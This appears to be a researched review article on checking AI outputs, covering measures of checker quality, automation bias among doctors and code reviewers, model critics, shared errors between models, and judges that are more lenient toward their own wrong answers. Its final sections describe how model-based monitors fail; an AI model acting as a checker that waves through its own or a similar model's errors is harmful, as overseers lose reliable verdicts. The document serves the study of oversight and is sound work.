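# Independence, accuracy and coverage in methods for checking AI outputs

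## What is a check on an AI output, and how are checks compared?

AI systems write answers, computer programs, mathematical proofs and lists of references, any of which can look right but be wrong. A check is a procedure that accepts or rejects such an output. The generator is the AI system that produced the output, and the checker is the person, model or program that carries out the check. Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys decades of work on test oracles, which are procedures for telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Machines can produce test inputs in bulk, but the bottleneck is deciding whether the program handled them correctly.

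Checkers of AI outputs fall into four families: people, other models, tests and lookups, and proof checkers. People are the most familiar; a solicitor, for example, might compare a chatbot's summary of a lease with the lease itself. A language model used to check an AI output is called a model judge. A student uses one when she asks a second chatbot whether the first explained photosynthesis correctly. Tests and lookups use ordinary software. A programmer might run an AI-written sorting function on a list whose correct order she already knows, or a librarian might search a catalogue to see whether a cited book exists. Proof checkers work on mathematics written in a formal language. They are part of proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If a student has an AI write a Lean proof that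 the square root of 2 is irrational, a small part of Lean called the kernel decides whether the proof is valid.

Each family holds the output up against something different, and each of those standards can itself be faulty.

| Checker | What it compares the output against | How that standard can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Own knowledge, plus any documents the person consults | Gaps in knowledge, misreading |
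| Model judge | Patterns from its training, plus any text in its prompt | Falsehoods in the training data, missing context |
| Test | The results that the test's author expects | The author misunderstood the task |
| Lookup | A record in a database or catalogue | The record is missing, outdated or mistaken |
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal logic and the exact statement to be proved | The statement does not express what its author meant |

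Barr and colleagues sort the standards used in software testing by where they come from. Some come from a specification, which states precisely what an output must satisfy. Engineers derive others from something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program. A few are implicit, such as the rule that almost no program should crash. Where none of these is adequate, a person has to supply the standard. The choice matters because a verdict is always relative to the standard used. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, recommend declaring the specification before the audit starts, so that two auditors who disagree can see whether they applied different rules. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which describes the agency's programme for checking software, contains an older version of the same distinction. Verification checks whether engineers are building the product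 right, and validation checks whether they are building the right product.

### The five measures

Checks on AI outputs can be compared on five separate measures, which are independence, accuracy, coverage, latency and cost. Ranking checks from weak to strong mixes these measures together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, has a table that labels compilation, type checking and tests "deterministic", a model judge "probabilistic" and expert review the "gold standard". These labels describe different properties. A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong or cover only a small part of what matters. A compiler will accept a sorting function that puts the list in reverse order. Independence is the degree to which a checker's errors are unrelated to those of the generator or of another checker. People use the word in so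 many ways that this section discusses it separately, after the other four measures.

The true-accept rate is the share of correct outputs that a checker accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Measuring accuracy requires both, because a useless checker can still have a high percentage of right verdicts. If 80% of a generator's outputs are correct, a checker that accepts everything is right 80% of the time but catches no errors. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, which means a false-accept rate of zero, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, which means a true-accept rate of 100%. They note that, in general, no oracle can be both.

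Coverage is the share of outputs, and of the properties that matter in them, on which a checker can give a verdict. Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle as a partial function, meaning that for some behaviour it returns neither "true" nor "false". Lean's kernel, for example, cannot give a verdict on a market forecast or a letter of condolence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes more generally that many important tasks are hard to formalise.

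A check may return no verdict even where it applies. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a language model that tries to prove that a given input-output pair satisfies a specification. If the pair violates the specification, the proof assistant Rocq will reject any purported proof the model submits. If the pair satisfies it, the model finds a proof with some probability, which may be well below one. A failed search is therefore not a verdict, and it counts against coverage. If failed searches are treated as rejections instead, they lower the true-accept rate rather than coverage.

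A check may also cover only some of an output's properties. Tests of a sorting function look at the order of the results and usually ignore the function's speed, memory use and handling of confidential data. A subtler gap is that a check can confirm every item the generator proposed without showing that the list is complete. Substituting 2 into the equation x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution, but if an AI lists 2 as the only solution, substituting it will not reveal that −2 is missing. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the difference between correctness and completeness, using "completeness" in a different sense from Barr and colleagues.

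Qian and Ge give an invented example in which every number is right but the conclusion is wrong. An AI agent reports that its new method beats the old one by 5.8 points on a benchmark, 58.1 to 52.3. The two methods ran on different versions of the test data, so the comparison is invalid. A reviewer who reruns the new method gets 58.1 again and is reassured, while one who compares the two configuration files finds the mismatch at once. The two checks cover different properties of the report.

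The same example shows how far checks can differ in latency, the time from receiving an output to giving a verdict on it. Qian and Ge report that comparing the files takes about three seconds and the rerun roughly 40 minutes on a graphics processor. Slower checks often use more labor or computing, but not always. An output may wait a week for an expert who then reads it in twenty minutes, while a thousand tests run in parallel can finish in a minute but use as much computing as if they had run one after another.

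The cost of a check also includes more than the expense of running it, and Qian and Ge divide it into three parts. Representation cost is the effort of putting an output into a checkable form, for instance by breaking a report into claims and linking each to its evidence. Checking cost is the human time, computing and fees that the check itself uses. Trust cost is what it takes to find out whether the check can be trusted, including the labelled examples used to measure its error rates. A test suite that costs pennies to run may have taken an engineer a week to write and another week to validate.

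### Four things called independence

In a footnote to *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain about the "profligate" use of the word "independence" in their field, where only statistical independence has a formal definition. The same complaint applies to AI, where calling a check independent may mean that its errors are unrelated to the generator's, that it has a separate origin, that it uses separate evidence, or that the checker has a separate interest.

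A user of a check ultimately needs its errors to be unrelated to the generator's. Errors are unrelated when knowing that the generator got a case wrong doesn't change the probability that the checker also gets it wrong. This property doesn't measure how often either one makes mistakes, so a coin toss is independent of every AI system even though it is worthless as a check.

A checker has a separate origin if it comes from a different source than the output it checks, such as another model family, codebase or person. The intuition behind using one is old and sound. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of asking a colleague to check one's arithmetic in the hope that the colleague will make different mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini divide this hope into two steps. Different working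 methods should lead to different products, and different products should fail on different occasions. Either step can fail to hold. For language models, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, counts a reviewer as "model-independent" if it is a different model, typically from a different developer, but notes that this guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors.

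A generator and its checker can make the same errors even without shared training data, because some cases are hard for everyone. Littlewood and colleagues take this idea from a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose a generator answers yes-or-no questions, and a checker with a wholly separate origin answers them too and accepts the generator's answer whenever the two agree. Half the questions are easy, and each party gets 10% of those wrong. The other half are hard, and each gets 50% of those wrong. On any single question, neither party's mistake influences the other's. Each is wrong on 30% of the questions overall, so if their errors were unrelated across the whole set, both would be wrong on 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 13%, the average of 1% on the easy questions and 25% on the hard ones. When the generator is wrong, the question was probably a hard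 one, so the checker accepts the wrong answer 43% of the time instead of 30%.

The gap between 13% and 9% is a covariance, which measures how much the questions that are hard for the generator also tend to be hard for the checker. If the checker were strong where the generator was weak, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than if their errors were unrelated. Littlewood and colleagues think this is a realistic aim for fault-finding methods, because a tester can choose methods that target different classes of fault.

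Separate evidence means that the checker consults a source of truth other than the generator's own account. Yin regards this as the property that decides whether a verdict deserves trust, and defines it strictly. Another language model's answer is external to the generator, but Yin does not count it as independent ground truth, because it comes from the same kind of error-producing process. The result of running a program or taking a physical measurement does count. Separate evidence is a good reason to expect the checker's errors to be unrelated to the generator's, but it too can fail. If a generator learned a wrong date from an encyclopaedia, a checker who looks the date up in that encyclopaedia will agree with it. A programmer who misreads a requirement in the same way as the generator will write tests that the faulty program passes. Yin describes a related failure, in which a well-calibrated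 checker takes its question from the model it is checking and so gives a sound verdict on the wrong question.

Separate interest concerns the checker's motive. NASA's overview gives the three-part definition of independence used by IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Technical independence means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the product. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the checking and chooses what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the budget. The managerial and financial conditions protect the checkers from pressure to ignore a fault when a deadline is near. Under Song's framework, a reviewer model should likewise not be subordinate to the generator, in case it defers to it. But motive is only one cause of error, since an auditor with no stake in the outcome can share the developer's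 misconception and will then approve the mistake in good faith.

People often use separate origin, evidence and interest as proxies for unrelated errors because a buyer or regulator can inspect them in advance. Finding out whether a particular generator and checker actually make unrelated errors requires comparing their mistakes case by case.

### What an acceptance is worth

A user who sees that a checker has accepted an output wants to know how likely the output is to be correct. That probability depends on how often the generator is right as well as on the checker's two accuracy rates, so neither rate gives it directly.

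Suppose a checker with a true-accept rate of 95% and a false-accept rate of 30% reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 80% are correct. It accepts 760 of the 800 correct outputs and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so about 93% of the 820 accepted outputs are correct. If the false-accept rate were 5% instead, the checker would accept only 10 wrong outputs, and about 99% of the 770 accepted outputs would be correct. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong would fall from about one in 14 to one in 77.

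This is Bayes' rule, which Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes for a single check as

r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

where p is the share of outputs that are correct before the check, β is the true-accept rate, α is the false-accept rate and r is the chance that an accepted output is correct. The rule is easier to carry in the head as odds. Before the check the odds of correctness are 4 to 1, and acceptance multiplies them by β/α. With a false-accept rate of 30% the multiplier is about 3.2 and the odds become 12.7 to 1. With 5% the multiplier is 19 and the odds are 76 to 1. The coin toss has a multiplier of exactly 1.

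Raising the true-accept rate improves the accepted outputs much less than lowering the false-accept rate does. If the checker with the 30% false-accept rate accepted every correct output instead of 95% of them, the share of its acceptances that are correct would rise only from 92.7% to 93.0%. A higher true-accept rate means fewer correct outputs are rejected, which may be very valuable, but it hardly makes an acceptance more trustworthy. The generator's accuracy matters more. If only half its outputs were correct, 76% of the original checker's acceptances would be correct.

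### Whose errors to measure

The arithmetic is valid as long as it uses the right false-accept rate. Aksu's derivation assumes that, given whether an output is correct, the checker's errors are independent of the generator's. The same false-accept rate then applies to any generator. Without this assumption, the rate depends on which wrong outputs the checker is given.

Researchers often estimate a checker's false acceptance rate by inserting mistakes into correct work and counting how many the checker lets through. The method is convenient because the researcher knows where every mistake is. But inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than genuine ones, if only because clumsy wording can give them away, as Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond Imitation*. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a deeper reason to distrust the method: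 the chance of a false acceptance varies from one error to the next, and a checker that does very well on random errors can do badly on those its own generator tends to make. Han therefore insists on measuring the rate on the generator's own wrong outputs, not on synthetic errors or errors from another system.

The two false-accept rates in the worked example could belong to the same checker. Suppose it accepts 5% of planted errors, and a user concludes that its acceptances are 99% reliable. But suppose it also has a blind spot, a kind of error that it always or nearly always accepts, and 53 of the generator's 200 wrong outputs fall into it. The checker accepts all 53, plus 5% of the other 147, which is about 7 more. That makes 60 of the 200 wrong outputs, so its false-accept rate on this generator is 30%, and its acceptances are 93% reliable. The test with planted errors would have revealed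 this only if whoever planted them happened to think of that kind of error. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot would not help with those 53 outputs.

Measuring on natural errors is also difficult, because someone must first establish which of the generator's outputs are wrong, and errors that nobody has noticed cannot be counted. Barr and colleagues define ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that it is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. In practice, people use a more expensive check instead, very often the verdict of a human expert, who also accepts some wrong outputs.

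## How well do people catch errors in AI outputs?

Human experts miss errors too, even though their verdicts are often used as ground truth, and seeing an AI's answer can change which errors they miss. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can show doctors advice known to be wrong and record how the doctors respond. There is less evidence on programmers, although they now review far more AI output than they did two years ago.

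### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did, according to NEJM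 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The average understates the harm from a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the sound ones helped both groups equally, the whole gap came from the three cases with wrong recommendations, and the drop on those was about 28 points.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system's natural errors instead of planted ones. The system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and kept or changed their original answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 of their own answers from wrong to right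 and 23 from right to wrong.

That is a good trade overall, but when CORA was wrong and the physicians had started out right, they gave up their correct answer in 35% of cases. Physicians who thought that none of CORA's cited sources supported its wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and a physician already inclined to give in may have read the sources more generously. Still, a citation doesn't work as a check if the reader misjudges what it supports.

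Ordinary clinics may differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they caught.

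### Programmers who review code

Capers Jones found in 2008 that formal inspections, in which colleagues read code systematically, uncovered 60 to 65% of latent defects, while most forms of testing uncovered about 30%. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) still cites these figures, but they predate AI-written code and come from a slower style of review than most companies use today.

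Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, offer a more recent baseline. They planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in programs of 75 to 528 lines and had 29 experienced developers review them. Those working without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Reviews took roughly 40 minutes each.

People had written those programs, and the evidence on AI-written code is less direct. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a security scanner on 675 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, and the scanner flagged a new weakness in 15.4% of them. Among the requests written with the coding tool Cursor, it flagged 20.0% of those that maintainers had rejected and 11.1% of those they had accepted. Human review may have filtered out some of the weak code, but scanner alerts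 are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and maintainers reject changes for many other reasons.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) summarises an older user study by Perry and colleagues in which people accepted a specific flaw. Of the participants who had help from an early OpenAI coding model, 36% wrote code that would let an attacker insert database commands, compared with 7% of those without it. The model is long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's tools.

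Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may not make them more careful. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the gaze of 32 participants as they reviewed code with or without such a label, and found that they spent more time on labelled code but did not scrutinize it more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests.

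### How a reviewer's errors come to follow the AI's

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It usually starts when reviewers see the AI's answer before working out their own. They then anchor on that answer, meaning they start from it and adjust too little.

Psychologists measure this pull as the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

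where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist thinks that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, hears 60% from an AI and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier one.

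Moving halfway towards advice can be rational if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement. But people also move towards bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts abandoned correct estimates because of wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7%, and they cite rates of 6 to 11% from other medical specialties.

Reviewers also search less. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Some of that gap is probably sensible, since normal scans may be easier to read. Tufano and colleagues found that developers who started from a ChatGPT review commented on 371 distinct lines of code in total, compared with 484 in the same number of unaided reviews.

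*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reviewer error that result from an AI's mistakes. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following the AI's wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the AI didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how strong this dependence can get. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. An independent checker would make errors at the same rate in both situations, but their error rate rose from about 20% to about 80%. Since the researchers chose which suggestions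 would be wrong, so large a gap is unlikely to be explained by some mammograms being hard for both the AI and the readers. The suggestions' error rate was high for a medical product, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

### Answering before looking

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 study of 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are measures that make people think at this point. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding first among the measures that reduce over-reliance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to meet such a requirement with meaningless text.

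People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can still be misled, though. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded their own answers before CORA's appeared, and many then gave up correct ones.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders by assigning 70 American clinicians either to see a customised GPT-4's analysis first or to write their own first and then revise it. The AI-first group scored 85% and the own-answer-first group 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

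The researchers planted no errors and the AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it was usually right. The apparent advantage of seeing the AI's answer first therefore applies when the advice is good. The trial can't show which order helps people catch more errors when the advice is bad.

Participants who answered first took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 in the other group, but the difference was not significant. After the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. The added time was small only because both groups had to work through the whole case anyway. A programmer who wrote her own version of every AI-written function before reviewing it would save no time by using the AI.

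The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI in this trial. Two opinions are independent only if neither party sees the other's before answering, but Everett and colleagues put the clinician's answer in the same prompt that told the AI to analyse the case first. In a sample of cases from the own-answer-first group, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% for AI analyses written without seeing a clinician's answer.

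### Experts, novices and outputs beyond the reviewer's skill

Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but it doesn't make their judgment independent of the AI. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 45.5% when they were wrong, so their error rate tripled. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than their seniors do.

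Novices also gain the most when the AI is right. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers found 69% of aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI help, while very experienced readers' detection rates hardly changed. The inexperienced readers also read faster with AI help, but their specificity, the share of people without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, however, a junior and a senior radiologist each took about 15 seconds longer per case with AI help.

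If a reviewer always defers to the AI, their approval is no evidence that its answer is correct. Most novices don't always defer, but the less a person knows about a subject, the closer they come to approving whatever the AI says.

Explanations do not always help people catch errors in AI outputs. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easier than doing the task. If reviewers can't verify the explanation, they have to take it on trust along with the output.

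The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did the simple task of reviewing AI-suggested annotations, and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study give in to wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger when they did.

### Do model critics help?

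Another approach is to give the reviewer a second model that points out possible errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is the best-known early example. It wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code for human reviewers, who caught more bugs with it than without it. It also reported bugs that did not exist.

Tufano and colleagues got a less encouraging result with an ordinary GPT-4 review. The review contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from it ended up with a median of 50%, the same as unaided developers. If the model and the developers had missed problems independently, together they should have caught about 71%. Some problems were no doubt hard for both, but the developers also barely looked beyond the issues the model had flagged, and the ones they added to their reports were mostly minor. Tufano and colleagues suggest withholding the automated review until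 the person has finished, which is again the answer-first remedy.

The critique saved developers no time. In a third condition, developers received a review, supposedly written by a model, that listed every planted problem. They kept nearly all of its comments but took about as long as before, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

Critics have improved a great deal since then. The model reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs when asked to explain the fault and propose a fix, and other models judged that nearly all the rejections of buggy programs identified the planted fault. But the reviewers also rejected 16% of correct programs. At these rates, if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the critic flags all or nearly all of them, along with about 14 correct ones. A person who reads only flagged programs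 then has about 24 to read instead of 100, but more than half of the alarms are false. If 30 programs are buggy, there are about 30 real alarms and 11 false ones. The study did not time human reviewers, so it is unknown how much time this would save overall. People who see many false alarms may also start to ignore the critic.

Nine developers at the telecoms company Ericsson used an earlier tool for fifteen days, according to *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025). Four said that it saved them time. Two complained of factual errors and three of comments on irrelevant parts of the code.

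The clearest evidence that a critic can counter automation bias comes from a trial with planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light showed where to look harder without explaining what was wrong. Because the physicians received both aids together, the trial can't separate their effects.

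AI critics can also check material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and praised the reviews for finding faults in the papers' underlying code. One scientist admitted that they don't regularly read such code because it takes too long. Another thought the AI's criticism was right but hadn't gone through all the code, so couldn't be certain.

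### The broadest checkers, while their time lasts

The case for human review is that people can judge many kinds of things, such as whether an argument is sensible, whether a letter is tactful, or whether a patch that passes its tests belongs in the project. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that automated methods can verify only claims that can be checked against a source. A senior engineer can look up what an AI assistant says about a software library, but someone with experience has to judge whether the assistant's design advice reflects expert practice or a bad habit from its training data, because no document can settle that. Liu and colleagues want AI systems to write out the reasoning behind such advice so that people can inspect it once and reuse the verdict, since inspecting it afresh each time takes too much work.

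People can judge almost any output, but they have time to check only some, and the number of outputs is growing much faster than the number of reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Over the same period, human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others.

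The amount of code nearly tripled while the number of comments per line fell by somewhat more than half, so the total number of comments was roughly the same as before, or slightly higher. This suggests that human attention stayed roughly constant.

Formal sign-off declined less than review comments did. A second person still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, a similar share to 2024. For accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, often through automation, the share fell below 30%. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less, and Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline only as a warning sign. They propose that auditors sample projects and question the people responsible, without AI help, about how and why the work was done.

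Fatigue adds to the problem of volume, though most of the evidence for it is testimony. One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds a few hours of reading AI-written code more draining than twice as many hours of writing code. At the software company Honeycomb, pull requests have roughly doubled in a year while the number of engineers has grown by only about 40%, and a backlog is growing. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow there, told LeadDev that people who review code all day "become tired and start stamping everything". Honeycomb's compliance rules require a human to review every change, and its engineers are debating whether the reviewer may simply approve changes that a separate instance of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, has already reviewed.

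## How independent is one AI model as a check on another?

Whether a second Claude can replace Honeycomb's human reviewers depends partly on whether it would miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. Researchers have studied this mainly with exam-style problems, because the known answers let them count how often two models both get the same problem wrong.

### What a model judge does

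In the simplest arrangement, a model judge receives a question and the generator's answer, decides whether the answer is correct, and usually explains its verdict. For example, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, gave models a medical image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked for "correct" or "incorrect", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief justification.

A judge can also return a score, and the user must then choose the minimum score for acceptance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) scored claims by the probability that each of 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) assigned to the answer "yes". With the cut-off at 50%, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims on average, because the models leaned towards "yes". Stricter cut-offs reduced this to 13.3%.

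If someone has the right answer, the judge only needs to decide whether the generator's answer matches it. Jin and colleagues graded their experiments this way, and a human expert agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 answers. This method works well for benchmarks but can't be used for questions that nobody has answered. Judges with a scoring guide can also rank models well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), one such judge and a group of human experts both closely reproduced the benchmark's ranking of models. But a judge can rank models correctly and still accept many individual errors.

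In two other variants, the judge either solves the problem itself before comparing results or goes through the generator's solution step by step. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both variants and a plain request for a verdict, and found the same main patterns with all three. One reason may be that judges often solve the problem without being asked to.

A judge that checks answers against its own solution will tend to reject correct answers to problems it can't solve. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up identical is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the colour Alice moved. The generator got this right, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 1/5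 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

If the judge makes the same mistake as the generator, on the other hand, it accepts a wrong answer. For a judge that accepts only answers matching its own, the false-accept rate is therefore

α = P(judge wrong, given generator wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong)

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

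Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

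Suppose a judge also fails on half of the questions the generator gets wrong. It would accept 17% of the generator's errors if their wrong answers matched only by chance, and 30% if they matched 60% of the time.

Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance without any link between them, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Also, if the answer key is mistaken, two accurate models will both be marked wrong for giving the same right answer. That would inflate agreement most among the best models, which make few genuine errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong, including one on which all 37 chose the same option. Such a question could reflect a blind spot shared by every model or a misprint in the key.

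Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers too often for tempting wrong options to be a likely explanation. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer wanting a checker with a separate origin could easily have picked this pair.

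Models may share errors for several reasons. Developers train them on much of the same text, so a falsehood that is common on the web can end up in all of them. Developers also use similar architectures and training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs, which can pass on its mistakes. Kim and colleagues had no data on training sets and couldn't separate these causes, but compared models by developer, architecture and accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on errors, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more.

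More accurate models were also more likely to agree on their errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. As models improve, they may make fewer of the easily avoided errors that differ between models, so that more of the remaining errors are ones every model finds hard to avoid.

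### Leniency towards a model's own errors

A model should be least independent when it judges its own output. Jin and colleagues tested this with six small open-weight models on five datasets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on.

Each model first checked its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The overall results imply that they accepted a little over 80% of their correct ones, so an acceptance was little better evidence than a coin toss, multiplying the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.15.

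That result alone doesn't show that the models were lenient towards themselves, because a judge that accepts nearly everything will also accept its own errors. Jin and colleagues therefore collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge every one, with no indication of who had written it. All acceptances in this experiment were false. They analysed the 122,364 verdicts with a statistical model that, leaving out its adjustments for individual questions and answers, has the form

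log(odds of acceptance) = checker + generator + dataset + own

The odds of acceptance are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. The checker term accounts for judges that are more lenient overall, and the generator term accounts for models whose errors are more convincing to all judges. The "own" term applies only when checker and generator are the same model. Its exponential is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance are multiplied when a model judges its own error instead of a comparable error from another model. A ratio of 1 would mean that models are no more lenient toward their own errors.

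| Model | Odds ratio for own errors | 95% confidence interval | Acceptance of an own error, if a comparable error from another model had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 90% |

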